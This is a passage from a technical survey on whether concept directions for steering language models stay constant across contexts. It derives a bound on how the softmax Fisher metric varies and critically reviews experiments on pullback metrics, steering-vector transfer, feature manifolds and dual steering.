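as large as possible, where ε is a small positive number. A step in such a direction affects predictions more around the changed sentences than around the paraphrases. The best 16 directions form a subspace. For comparison, they build a second subspace from the covariance of the hidden-state displacements themselves, which records where hidden states move but not what the movement does to predictions.

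Tanvir and Zhong first checked whether Euclidean distance was a good enough guide to a displacement's effect on predictions. Among pairs of displacements whose lengths differed by at most 10%, the change of meaning shifted the prediction at least twice as much as the paraphrase did in 24% of cases for Mistral, 17% for Gemma, 13% for Qwen2.5 and 6% for LLaMA-3. In Mistral the share ranged from 52% at layer 17 to below 1% at some late layers. Displacements of nearly equal Euclidean length therefore often have unequal effects on predictions. However, they did not count cases where the paraphrase had the larger effect, so these figures don't show how reliably prediction-based distance tracks meaning.

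The main results cover seven language models with 4 to 16 billion parameters:

| Test | Fisher subspace | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence after taking the subspace component from a sentence with a changed meaning | 3.79 | 2.04 when everything outside the subspace comes from that sentence; 0.003 when the subspace component comes from a paraphrase |
| How often the nearest of six candidate sentences is the paraphrase | 88.5% | 87.3% with the full hidden state; 80.3% with a random subspace; 79.1% with the covariance subspace |
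| Distance between subspaces estimated from different samples, by model (lower is better) | 2.33–2.96 | 2.43–3.06 with the covariance subspace |

The clearest result comes from the replacement test, where sixteen directions out of thousands had more effect on the prediction than all the rest together. This held for each of the three groups of sentences in every model. The gains in retrieval and stability are small. Tanvir and Zhong also report a distance of 0.993 to 0.998 between the Fisher and covariance subspaces, where 1 means orthogonal. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would be about 0.998 apart, so the Fisher and covariance subspaces overlap little more than random ones would.

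The method uses differences in the metric between sentences with similar wording. If the metric were the same around paraphrases and changed sentences, F_sc and F_sp would be equal, and the ratio could only favour directions to which predictions are sensitive in general. Some of the reported advantage may come from this general sensitivity, which the covariance subspace does not take into account. The main comparisons do not include a metric computed from a single sentence or one averaged over all the texts, so they do not show how large a neighbourhood can be before its average metric poorly approximates the metrics inside it.

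## How far the metric stays nearly constant

If the metrics in a neighbourhood are nearly equal, their average can replace them. More generally, global directions can be viewed as an approximation that holds wherever the metric barely changes. At the softmax, one can calculate how much the metric can change between two hidden states.

### A bound at the softmax

A step δ from λ to λ + δ changes the logit of each token y by s_y = δ·γ_y. Let D be the range of these changes, the largest minus the smallest. Then for every displacement v,

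e^(−D) · vᵀG(λ)v ≤ vᵀG(λ+δ)v ≤ e^D · vᵀG(λ)v

The proof takes three steps:

1. The new probability of token y is p(y)·exp(s_y)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(s_y) under the old probabilities. Z lies between the smallest and largest values of exp(s_y), so no probability grows or shrinks by more than a factor of e^D.
2. The squared length vᵀGv is the variance of v·γ_y, and a variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number. The new variance is therefore no larger than the average squared distance from the old mean, taken with the new probabilities.
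3. That average contains the same squared distances as the old variance, with weights at most e^D times as large. The new variance is therefore at most e^D times the old one. Exchanging the two hidden states gives the lower limit.

Statisticians call the underlying property generalized self-concordance. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) defines it as a limit on a function's third derivative along any line, which must be at most a constant times the length of the step times the second derivative. Applied to A, whose second derivatives form the metric, the property limits the percentage by which the metric can change per unit of distance. *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (Bach, 2009) uses it to avoid assuming a minimum curvature, which can be tiny when predictions are confident. *FIRAL* (2024), which presents a method for choosing which examples to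 label, proves the property for the softmax, with a constant equal to twice the largest logit change relative to a reference class. This constant is never smaller than D. The proof covers only lengths measured along the step itself, while the argument above covers every v.

The same bound limits the error of the second-order formula for KL divergence. The exact divergence is

KL(p_λ ‖ p_λ+δ) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀG(λ + tδ)δ dt

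A fraction t of the step has a range of tD, so integrating the bound shows that the actual divergence, divided by ½δᵀG(λ)δ, lies between 2(e^(−D) + D − 1)/D² and 2(e^D − D − 1)/D². *Non-asymptotic Oracle Inequalities for the Lasso and Group Lasso* (2012) contains a two-sided bound of this form for logistic regression with two classes, and *Mixability made efficient* (2021) uses the upper bound for many classes.

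Part of the change in G may be a uniform rescaling, which affects neither angles nor which steering direction disturbs predictions least. For the rest of the change, the bound implies that two vectors orthogonal at λ have a cosine of at most tanh(D/2) at λ + δ. It also limits how much more an outdated steering direction disturbs predictions than the best one. Wang and colleagues prove that, to second order, steering with the wrong metric disturbs predictions at most (a + b)²/(4ab) times as much as steering in the best direction, where a and b are the smallest and largest ratios between squared lengths under the two metrics. Here b/a is at most e^D, so the factor is at most cosh²(D/2).

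| D | Change in squared length | Largest cosine between vectors that were orthogonal | Largest cost of the old direction (best = 1) | Actual KL divided by the second-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 to 1.11 times | 0.05 | 1.0025 | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.37 to 2.7 times | 0.46 | 1.27 | 0.74 to 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.0067 to 148 times | 0.99 | 37.6 | 0.32 to 11.4 |

At D = 0.1 one can treat the metric as constant for almost any purpose. At D = 5 the guarantee is too loose to be of much use, although the metric may change far less than it allows. In a vocabulary of two tokens, every squared length is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the first token's probability. Raising that token's log-odds by 5 multiplies p(1 − p) by 113 if p starts at 0.001, but leaves it unchanged if p goes from 0.076 to 0.924. A single token can also make D large even if it is too unlikely to matter in either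 context.

### How large D is in practice

When D is small, the prediction hardly changes. Logit changes with range D have a variance of at most D²/4, so by the integral above the KL divergence is at most D²/8. For D = 0.1, that is 0.00125 nats. Raising an answer's probability from 10% to 90% changes its log-odds by 4.4, so D must be at least 4.4. The bound therefore guarantees a nearly constant metric only over steps that are too small for most steering.

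No one appears to have measured D between real contexts, but token probabilities give a lower limit, because the odds between any two groups of tokens change by a factor of at most e^D. If a model gives French words 1% of the probability after an English text and 99% after a French one, the odds change by a factor of 9,801. D is then at least about 9.2, and the bound would allow squared lengths to differ by the same factor of 9,801.

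Picozzi had pairs of language models read the same text and measured the distance between their predictions, with each prediction written as a vector of square roots of probabilities. The median distance was between 0.30 and 0.71. For one model to move between two predictions that far apart, D would have to be at least 1.2 for a distance of 0.30 and at least 3.2 for 0.71 (for a distance r, the minimum is 4 arccosh(1/(1 − r²/2))). So even two models' predictions for the same text are typically too far apart for the bound to be tight.

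Interventions vary more widely in size. Picozzi's tests along short paths changed log-odds by 0.05 to 0.4, while his edits of single facts in GPT-2 raised the log-odds of the new answer by 5. Wang and colleagues steered verb forms to concept probabilities between 0.3 and 0.9, and moving from 0.3 to 0.9 requires a D of at least 3.0.

Small distances between contexts can also add up along a chain. If each context is within D = 0.1 of the next, the first and the fifty-first can be 5 apart.

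Text generation adds another source of change, because steering one token affects the text that follows. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute the softmax metric at zero steering, average it over texts that the unsteered model generates, and keep it fixed while they optimise the steering vectors. They bound the resulting error by the sum of two terms, one proportional to the size of the current steering vector and the other to the total size of the earlier ones. The second term's constant includes the square root of the vocabulary size, which is about 358 for 128,000 tokens. The bound proves that the fixed metric is accurate for small enough vectors, but Entesari and colleagues stress that it guarantees nothing for large ones. Their bound on the error from the current vector is also absolute, so it can be uninformative about directions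 in which G is already close to zero, whereas the e^D bound is relative and applies to those directions too.

### Directions at different layers

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometric Wall* that the pullback metric JᵀGJ at an intermediate layer varies with both the prediction and the Jacobian. The e^D bound covers only the variation due to the prediction. Zaher and colleagues measured how curved the sets of hidden states are in two Gemma 2 models, but they used Euclidean distance and did not compute the pullback metric.

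A direction can be global at one layer but not at another. A small displacement v at one layer becomes J(h)v at a later one, where J now stands for the Jacobian of the layers in between. If J(h)v varies with h, a displacement that is constant across contexts at the earlier layer will vary at the later one. Similarly, a constant displacement at the later layer may require a different displacement in each context at the earlier one.

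The structure of transformers limits how fast the metric can change. Each layer adds an output g(h) to the hidden state h, so a small change v in h becomes v plus the change it causes in g. If the Euclidean length of that added change is never more than 10% of v's, one layer multiplies the squared length of v by between 0.81 and 1.21. The squared lengths in two contexts can therefore differ by a factor of at most 1.49 after one layer and about 600 after 16. Wang and colleagues multiply similar factors to bound how much the metric can differ between directions, and they note that the changes in different layers may cancel.

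Normalization makes J vary even where the rest of the computation is linear. Current models commonly use RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state by r, the root mean square of its entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Leaving those constants aside, a small displacement v at h becomes

(1/r) · ( v − (v·h / ‖h‖²) h )

The operation removes the component of v along h and divides the rest by a number that depends on the context. If v has a Euclidean cosine of c with h, it turns by an angle whose sine is |c|. Unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions have cosines of about 0.016, so v would turn by less than 1°, while a cosine of 0.5 would turn it by 30°. Even when v hardly turns, its length after normalization depends on r. LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the mean of the entries.

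Inside a layer, only g receives the normalized hidden state, while h continues unchanged alongside it. Wang and colleagues conclude that passing through many such layers does not by itself create new directions of zero length. The normalization just before the unembedding has no such bypass. A small displacement along h there leaves the prediction unchanged, and so has zero length, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since h differs between contexts, so does the direction of zero length, and the metric there cannot be constant. Adding a fixed vector before the final normalization therefore doesn't change log-odds by a fixed amount, whereas adding it to λ would. If one adds ever larger multiples of v, the normalized state approaches a multiple of v whatever the text was, so the prediction stops depending on the text.

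Wang and colleagues report that the pullback metric's effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the metric, varies widely across contexts. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the median over 100 contexts was 117 out of 768, and the middle half of the contexts ranged from 39 to 152. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the upper quartile was 2.5 to 4.6 times the lower one, depending on the layer. Rescaling a metric does not change its effective rank, so these metrics differ by more than a scale factor. The contexts for the two larger models were already similar, because the researchers kept only those in which the three most likely next tokens were verb forms belonging to the concept. However, they estimated the effective ranks for these two models from only the 50 leading directions.

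The metric at one layer also poorly predicts the best direction at another. For the same concept and hidden state, Wang and colleagues computed one direction with the softmax metric G and another with JᵀGJ. The median cosine between the two directions was 0.11 to 0.29 in GPT-2 Small and 0.65 to 0.78 in the larger models.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) provides less direct evidence about layers. Billa passed hidden states from each layer of Gemma-2-2B directly through the final normalization and the unembedding vectors. For five kinds of question, such as arithmetic and capital cities, this never gave the right answer at layers 0 to 15 and began to work between layers 18 and 24. Difference-in-means vectors for particular answers, computed separately at each layer, had no effect at the middle layer but worked at late ones. At layer 5, a small nonlinear network still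 recovered 91% of the answers to questions about sequences, such as the next day of the week.

Middle-layer differences between answers evidently do not reach the softmax as a useful change in λ. A global direction could still exist at the middle layers because, as Billa notes, reading hidden states through the model's own unembedding measures only their alignment with that projection. It doesn't test whether any linear probe could recover the answer. The final normalization is also poorly matched to earlier layers, and a learned correction made answers readable two to five layers sooner. In a separate test on refusal in Llama-3.2-1B, a difference-in-means vector worked at the middle layer, so the useful layer depends on the concept and the model.

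### Tests of the second-order formula

Picozzi's 99 comparisons, in which the actual KL divergence was 0.948 to 1.224 times the predicted one, used small steps at intermediate layers. At the softmax, a ratio of 1.224 is possible only if D is at least 0.58. At an intermediate layer, curvature in the rest of the network can also cause errors. If f is the function that takes h to λ, the next term in the approximation is

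⅙ E[ ((γ − φ)·Jδh)³ | λ ] + ½ (Jδh)ᵀ G f''(δh, δh)

The first part measures how skewed the logit changes are under the current prediction. The second part contains f'', the second derivatives of f, and is zero if the remaining layers are linear. The second part can be large even when D is small, because it depends on how fast J changes.

Predictions that treat the metric as constant become less accurate as steps get larger. Before intervening, Picozzi predicted how many times more disturbance a step based on the Euclidean inner product would cause than one based on the pullback metric, for the same intended effect. He then measured 3,515 cases in 11 models at three step sizes. On average, the measured ratio was 0.918 of the prediction for the smallest steps, 0.860 for the middle ones and 0.755 for the largest, and it declined with step size in every model. At the largest size, a predicted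 fourfold advantage would shrink to about threefold. The median over all cases was higher, at 0.967, which suggests that a minority fell well short of the prediction. The test is lenient because errors that affect both steps equally cancel in the ratio.

Picozzi also tested changes whose size he did not choose. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, he set active sparse autoencoder features to zero, one at a time. Over 303 such changes, the predicted KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual one, compared with 0.896 for how strongly the feature had been active. The formula therefore put the changes in almost exactly the right order, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how accurate the predicted values were.

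Wang and colleagues checked the steering direction rather than the size of the divergence. They first derived a critical radius, within which the error is guaranteed to stay below a chosen fraction of the second-order term. They then built synthetic softmax models small enough to find the true least disturbing direction, with 300 cases at each of three sizes. The typical step was 82 to 1,183 times the critical radius, depending on model size, yet the median cosine between the calculated and true directions was 0.997 to 1.000. The direction stayed accurate so far beyond the radius partly because the radius depends on the metric's smallest eigenvalue, so it limits the error even in directions that hardly affect the prediction. The result is encouraging for moderate steps, but synthetic models may lack the curvature of a trained transformer.

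In their steering experiments on the two 8-billion-parameter models, they computed J once, at the starting point, and kept it for all 30 steps while updating G. Recomputing J at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results, which they attribute to noise in the estimates. This suggests that, within a single context, J changed little along the steering path compared with that noise. It isn't evidence that J is similar in two different texts.

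### What near-constancy can explain

When D and the change in J are both small, the different notions of "the same direction" nearly agree. At the softmax, the m-connection changes a vector by at most e^D − 1 times its Fisher length, or 10.5% for D = 0.1, and the e-connection does not change it. A fixed vector that is the least disturbing at the first hidden state is then almost the least disturbing at the second. This is a good reason to reuse a steering vector across contexts with similar predictions and similar Jacobians.

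A direction can be global without any of this. A probe with the same coefficients everywhere, or an offset that is the same in every context, involves no metric. Two directions can also stay orthogonal when the metric changes a lot, as the gender and royalty axes do in the four-word vocabulary.

A constant metric also doesn't make a concept linear. Hidden states for the days of the week could form a circle in a region where the metric doesn't change, so no single vector would lead from each day to the next. Whether one vector or one probe fits many contexts depends on how training arranged the hidden states. If the same gender probe works after English and French texts that are at least 9.2 apart in D, the e^D bound cannot explain why.

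## Measurements of how directions differ between contexts

The best direction for a concept can change between contexts. To study how much it changes in trained models, researchers have compared directions computed in different texts, differences between pairs of hidden states, and the shapes that hidden states form. These measurements capture different properties, and some of them seem to show that the metric changes when they don't actually show this.

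### Anisotropy, variation and curvature

A metric is anisotropic at a hidden state if steps of equal Euclidean length have different Fisher lengths depending on their direction. Wang and colleagues describe the pullback metric in GPT-2 Small as highly anisotropic, and argue that the Euclidean geometry behind common steering methods is therefore wrong. But anisotropy alone doesn't make the least disturbing direction vary between contexts. If the metric is diag(100, 1) at every hidden state, the least disturbing direction for the probe (1, 1) is about 44 degrees away from it, at (1, 100), in every context.

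Variation in the metric between hidden states can matter even when the anisotropy is mild. If the metric is diag(2, 1) at one hidden state and diag(1, 2) at another, the least disturbing directions for the probe (1, 1) are (1, 2) and (2, 1) respectively, which are 37° apart. A linear change of coordinates can turn the metric at any one hidden state into the identity if that metric is invertible, but no single change does this for both of these metrics, so variation can be detected only by comparing contexts.

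In this section, curvature refers to the shape of the set of hidden states a model produces, not to how a displacement affects the prediction. Hidden states could fill a flat plane while the metric changes from point to point, or lie on a circle while the metric stays constant.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* measured anisotropy in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It defines the effective dimension of the pullback metric as (Σμ)²/Σμ², where μ₁, μ₂, … are the metric's eigenvalues. This equals n when n eigenvalues are the same and the rest are zero. The median effective dimension was 23.3 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 24.8 for Gemma-2-9B, 30.1 for Mistral-7B and 47.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, or about 1% of the hidden state's dimensions. The effective dimension was 8–13 in early layers and 37–97 in late ones.

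Each of these values describes a single context, so we can't infer from them whether the sensitive directions differ between contexts. But they show how much a difference could matter. If one context is sensitive to some 25 directions out of about 4,000 and another context to a different 25, a step chosen for the first may have almost no effect in the second.

### The best direction in each context

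The researchers computed the most effective direction for each concept in several contexts. They had GPT-4.1 mini write one-sentence completions that expressed each of 50 concepts, such as trust or geographic locations, as well as neutral completions. They assigned a token to a concept if it appeared in that concept's completions but never in the neutral ones.

Let r_y be 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others, and let P be the total probability of the concept's tokens. A small displacement v of the hidden state changes P by approximately q·v, with

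q = Jᵀ Cov[γ, r | λ]

where J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers. The direction is then

v* = (JᵀGJ + 10⁻⁴ I)⁻¹ q

rescaled to have a Fisher length of 1. Apart from the small multiple of the identity, v* is the direction that raises P the most for a given small KL divergence.

They used the same eight neutral texts for every concept, with up to 16 token positions from each, and worked at five depths between 20% and 95% of each model. Two comparisons followed:

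- **Euclidean cosine.** In early layers, the directions for one concept in different contexts were nearly orthogonal. In later layers they became more similar to each other than to the directions for other concepts, but in most models the cosine stayed below 0.2.
- **Transfer.** The researchers took the direction from context j, applied it in context i and measured its alignment with the concept. Alignment here is the correlation, across the tokens weighted by their probability, between r and the logit changes that the displacement causes. They divided the result by the alignment of context i's own best direction. The average was below 0.1 in early layers and at most 0.4 in later ones.

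Neither comparison depends on how the directions are scaled. The Euclidean cosines alone would be weak evidence, because they depend on the coordinates and count components that barely affect the prediction. The transfer ratio does not have this problem. If the multiple of the identity is negligible, q in context i equals that context's pullback metric times v*ᵢ, and the ratio simplifies to

cosᵢ(v*ᵢ, v*ⱼ)

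which is the cosine between the two directions under the Fisher metric of context i. A ratio of 0.4 therefore corresponds to an angle of 66°, and a ratio of 0.1 to 84°.

To raise P by the same small amount, a direction with a Fisher cosine of c to the best direction causes 1/c² times as much KL divergence as the best direction does. This is about 6 times as much when c is 0.4 and 100 times as much when c is 0.1. The directions therefore differ substantially even when compared by their effect on predictions.

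### Three possible sources of the difference

Factors other than a changing metric could also explain these results. The formula for v* contains the softmax metric G, the Jacobian J and the covariance between the unembedding vectors and concept membership, and all three can change with the context. The earlier mathematical arguments were about how G(λ)⁻¹β varies when the probe β is fixed, but here the covector q also changes because it depends on the current probabilities.

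This matters even at the softmax, where J is the identity. In the vocabulary of "man", "woman" and "king", let "woman" be the concept's only token. The direction that raises its probability P most efficiently is (1, 0) at every hidden state, but the least disturbing direction for the fixed gender probe is (1, σ(a)), which varies with the hidden state. The directions differ because the probe measures only the log-odds of "woman" against "man", while P also rises when probability moves from "king" to "woman".

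Conversely, an incomplete token list can create variation that the gender probe does not have. When "queen" is in the vocabulary, the probe has the same best direction, (1, 0), everywhere. But if the generated sentences contain "woman" and not "queen", "woman" is again the concept's only token. The most efficient direction for raising P is then proportional to (1 − σ(b), −σ(a)), which is (1, −1) at (0, 0) and (1, −1.76) at (2, 0).

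The token lists in the experiment probably contain gaps and unrelated words, because a word is added if it appears even once in the concept's completions and never in a few hundred neutral sentences. The model then assigns probability to different words on the list in different contexts, and q depends on which words those are. The experiment shows that the most efficient way to promote a given list of words depends strongly on context, but not how much of this dependence comes from the metric.

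### How much the effect of one vector varies

The researchers also studied the opposite case, in which the vector stays the same and its effect varies. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each concept and added it to hidden states in 16,000 passages of 256 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. For a small step v, the change in the concept's probability is approximately a product of three factors:

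√(vᵀJᵀGJv) × √(P(1 − P)) × Corr(r, logit changes)

The first factor, capacity, is the Fisher length of the step. The second, responsiveness, depends only on how likely the concept's tokens already are. The correlation is the alignment from the transfer test.

The vector's effect was 84% smaller in the quarter of cases with the lowest capacity than in the quarter with the highest. In the same comparison for responsiveness, the effect was 95% smaller. When alignment was low, the vector could make the concept less likely.

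Low responsiveness is weak evidence about whether a direction is global, because the factor √(P(1 − P)) is about 16 times as large at P = 0.5 as at P = 0.001, even for a vector whose effect on log-odds is constant. Capacity and alignment are more relevant because they depend on how the remaining layers transform the displacement.

Alignment can differ greatly even within one text. The researchers added a vector for "green" at different positions in a short passage that gives the colours of two boxes and then asks for the colour of the blue one. The alignment was 0.88 at the word "green" and 0.14 at the final position, seven tokens later. Adding the vector at "green" had 3.2 times as large a first-order effect on the probability of "green" at the end as adding it at the final position. The two positions have different Jacobians, so the effect of the same displacement on the same prediction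 can depend heavily on later computation.

### Whether differences between hidden states agree

Other studies compare the displacements between hidden states, to test whether a concept's offset is the same in every context.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used Llama-2-7B-Chat to study 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The steering vector was the average, across questions, of the difference between the hidden states for the two answers. It worked more reliably when the differences for individual questions were closer to it in direction, and when the hidden states for the two kinds of answer were further apart along the vector, relative to their spread.

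Comparing each difference with their average, the steering vector, can make the differences seem more alike than they are. For a large set of differences of equal length, the mean cosine between two differences is the square of their mean cosine with the average. If their mean cosine with the steering vector is 0.5, their mean cosine with each other is only 0.25.

Low agreement between differences doesn't necessarily mean that a single direction is approximating a nonlinear representation, which is how Braun explains unreliable steering vectors. Suppose each difference is a constant concept vector plus unrelated variation that is orthogonal to it and twice as long. Each difference then has a cosine of about 0.45 with the concept vector, even though that vector is the same in every context. Averaging the differences over many questions would recover it. To distinguish this case from a nonlinear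 representation, one would have to check whether the variation is related to the context or changes what the vector does.

Braun also constructed steering vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed or fail on the same datasets. This would be expected if much of the difference between the vectors lies in directions that have little effect on the predictions. A low Euclidean cosine between two steering vectors therefore doesn't show that they have different effects.

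In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) allowed the displacement to depend on the context. They trained small additions to a model's attention layers to make its outputs express a requested concept. These additions stay fixed after training, but they change how the model combines information from different positions, so the displacement varies with the text. The researchers averaged this displacement over contexts for 150 concepts and six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared the average with an ordinary difference-in-means vector.

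The two agreed more closely for concepts that change a whole response in the same way, such as its language or output format, than for concepts that depend on the content, such as how to frame an argument. However, the experiment averaged the displacements across contexts before comparing, so it did not measure variation between contexts. For example, if the displacement is v + 2w in half the contexts and v − 2w in the rest, with v and w orthogonal and of equal length, the average is exactly v. The cosine between the average and v is then 1, although the cosine between the displacement and v is only 0.45 in every context.

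Conversely, a displacement could be the same in every context and still differ from the difference-in-means vector. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that a low cosine does not rule out some other fixed direction.

They also measured how the hidden states changed from one segment of a steered response to the next. Among responses to the same instruction, the similarity of these changes was 0.31–0.38 when each segment included the text before it, compared with 0.06 after shuffling. Adding a constant vector to all the hidden states in a response would not affect these changes, so their similarity is compatible with a fixed displacement. However, the shared instruction could produce the same similarity without any steering.

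### Curved feature manifolds as a rival explanation

The differences between a concept's hidden states can vary simply because the states lie on a curved line or surface, often called a feature manifold. Jafari and colleagues cite Modell and others (2025) as evidence that some concepts have this form. The effect could be large, as with the weekdays, which lie on a circle.

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle and the metric is Euclidean, the displacement from one day to the next keeps the same length but turns by 51° at each step. The displacement from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine of 0.62 with the one from Tuesday to Wednesday and −0.90 with the one from Thursday to Friday. The seven displacements add up to zero, so averaging them would give no steering vector. The cosines differ only because the position on the circle changes, but a researcher who saw only the cosines might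 conclude that the geometry of the space changes from place to place.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of curvature in sets of hidden states for four concepts: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each set, they trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress a hidden state into a few coordinates and then reconstruct it. They measured the length of a path in these coordinates by how far the reconstruction moves along it, plus a term for the reconstruction's uncertainty. For each of 500 random pairs of hidden states per set, they then divided the length of the shortest path between the two states by the straight-line distance between them in the compressed coordinates.

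Many pairs had ratios well above 1, and the distribution of ratios differed between the concepts. Raval and colleagues take this as evidence against a globally linear geometry. But the ratio is a doubtful measure of curvature because its numerator and denominator use different scales. If the reconstruction were a linear function that doubled all distances, every ratio would be 2 even though the hidden states were flat. If the reconstruction stretched some coordinates more than others, the ratios would also vary between pairs. A fairer comparison would divide by the straight-line distance between the reconstructed hidden states. The uncertainty term can raise the ratio further because it lengthens paths through regions where the autoencoders disagree.

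Raval and colleagues derived the metric in this experiment from the positions of the hidden states, using Euclidean distance between reconstructions, so it also does not depend on the model's predictions. It could therefore be strongly curved while the Fisher metric barely changed, or the other way round.

Their artificial data provide a cleaner test of the rival explanation. They generated two groups of points on part of a sphere, placed them in 512 dimensions and varied the sphere's radius. They then moved points from one group towards the other, either along a fixed vector or along a curved path. They built the curved path by mapping the points through a polynomial function and adding a fixed vector to the result, which displaces each original point differently. On strongly curved spheres, the curved path brought points closer to the other group and kept them closer to the sphere than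 the fixed vector did. The experiment used no language model and kept the metric Euclidean throughout, so curvature alone was enough to make a fixed vector perform worse.

A feature manifold can explain why the differences that Braun studied point in different directions. It explains the results in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* less directly, because those directions come from derivatives at one hidden state rather than from the positions of several. But the layers after a circular feature may have learned to compute the position on the circle. The direction that changes the computed position fastest points along the circle, so it turns as the position changes. A curved manifold would then explain why the Jacobian varies, and both explanations would be correct.

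One could test this by comparing contexts at the same point on the manifold. If curvature is the main cause, two texts about Monday on unrelated subjects should have similar directions for moving to Tuesday. If the directions differ, something else about the context must be changing the metric or the Jacobian. The contexts in the transfer experiment were all neutral, which gives some reason to doubt that different values of the concept caused most of the variation. Neutral texts can still differ in other features that affect the direction.

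### A loop test in image classifiers

*Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) measured holonomy, the rotation that remains after carrying vectors around a closed loop. The experiments used image classifiers rather than language models. One was a small network with two hidden layers, tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the other was ResNet-18, a convolutional network, tested on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each loop ran through 12 slightly altered versions of an image.

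Their transport rule used rotations fitted to hidden states, not the Fisher metric. They first rescaled the hidden states to remove differences in overall spread. For each step around the loop, they selected nearby hidden states from a common pool and found the rotation that best aligned the set at the start with the set at the end. They multiplied these rotations to get the holonomy H and reported its normalised difference from the identity, ‖H − I‖/(2√p), where p is the number of dimensions. This value is 0 for no net rotation and 1 for the largest possible difference. Because the rule allows only rotations, it ignores stretching and shear.

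At the largest radius reported in detail, the average was 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ in the first MNIST layer, 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ in the second, and 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the two CIFAR-10 layers. With 512 dimensions, a value of 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ would correspond to rotating a single plane by about a thousandth of a degree.

It's doubtful that these values measure a rotation. In a separate test, a loop that never left its starting point gave 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, a larger value than several loops that moved away from theirs. In the printed method, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis reduce noise by using the same hidden states, with the same centre, at both ends of each step. The best rotation of a set of points onto itself is the identity, so the holonomy should be exactly zero for any network, and rounding errors could produce the tiny values. Their code may differ from the printed formulas. When they selected separate sets for the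 two ends, the result rose by 0.22, which they attribute to mismatched points.

The experiment therefore provides no evidence about parallel transport of concept directions in language models. A useful version would use the connection under study and include two controls, a loop of zero length and a network whose correct answer is known to be nonzero.

### Separating the metric from the Jacobian

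To find out how much a changing metric contributes, an experiment should keep the probe fixed and vary G and J separately. Let β be a fixed probe at the softmax. In context i, the least disturbing displacement at an earlier layer is proportional to

(JᵢᵀGᵢJᵢ)⁻¹ Jᵢᵀβ

assuming the inverse exists. One could replace Gᵢ with the softmax metric from another context j, replace Jᵢ with the other context's Jacobian, or replace both. Each resulting displacement should then be applied in context i, scaled to raise the probe's reading by the same small amount. The increase in KL divergence over the best displacement would show how much each replacement matters.

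A small example shows why replacing both at once is not enough. It uses the three-word vocabulary and the gender probe β = (1, 0). The first context has λ = (0, 0) and the identity as its Jacobian. The second has λ = (2, 0) and a Jacobian that adds the first entry of a displacement to its second entry. The table shows the results of applying each displacement in the first context.

| Metric G from | Jacobian J from | Displacement | KL divergence (best = 1) |
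|---|---|---|---|
| First context | First context | (1, 0.50) | 1.00 |
| Second context | First context | (1, 0.88) | 1.19 |
| First context | Second context | (1, −0.50) | 2.33 |
| Second context | Second context | (1, −0.12) | 1.51 |

Replacing only the Jacobian does more harm than replacing both, because the two errors partly cancel. An experiment that transfers the complete direction would measure the 1.51 and miss the much larger effect of replacing the Jacobian alone.

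Some comparisons separate the effects of G and J without replacing either. At the softmax input, any change in the best direction for a fixed probe must come from G. If two contexts have the same predictions, any difference between them at an earlier layer must come from J. If their predictions differ slightly, the e^D bound limits the effect of that mismatch.

Paraphrases, texts on different subjects and texts in different languages could give very different results, so a single average over all pairs would not show the range of contexts in which one vector is adequate. Researchers can only approximate the pullback metric in large models, so some of the measured difference may be numerical error. Repeating the calculation in the same context with independent estimates would show how much.

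The necessary methods already exist. One could apply the transfer test from *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* to the least disturbing directions of the fixed softmax probe that Wang and colleagues use, exchanging G and J separately.

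## Steering experiments comparing fixed and recomputed directions

If the best direction for a concept differs between contexts, a fixed steering vector should disturb predictions more than a direction computed for each context, and steering experiments can measure the difference.

Recomputing a direction can mean choosing a new one for each context, or updating it as the hidden state moves during steering. In the three-word vocabulary of "man", "woman" and "king", only choosing a new direction for each context mattered, because a single displacement could reach the same endpoint as the curved path. Most experiments do both at once, so they can't show which one helps.

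### Dual steering at the softmax

Park and colleagues presented dual steering at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The rule is

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

where t sets the strength. For a suitable t, it gives the hidden state that reaches a chosen probe reading with the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction, if such a state exists. Their main theorem adds that this state also has the smallest off-target divergence if the predictions at λ₀ and at all hidden states with that reading are concept-factorizable.

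The proof also assumes that the probability of the concept is σ(β·λ + b) at every hidden state, so all states with the same value of β·λ have the same concept distribution. The on-target part of the divergence is then the same for all of these states, so minimising the total divergence among them also minimises the off-target part.

Adding multiples of a fixed vector δ to λ₀ instead minimises KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ₀), with the arguments in the opposite order, for a given value of δ·φ(λ). The on-target part of this divergence depends on the total probability of the word pairs after steering, so moving probability from the pairs to neutral words can lower the divergence. Park and colleagues use this to explain why a fixed vector sometimes makes unrelated words more likely.

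Dual steering can't follow its rule indefinitely. φ is an average of unembedding vectors, so it must stay within the region that such averages can reach. In the three-word vocabulary, raising the probability of "woman" while holding "king" at one third can't take "woman" above two thirds. Park and colleagues therefore take small steps in λ. At each step they solve

(Cov[γ | λ] + αI) v = β

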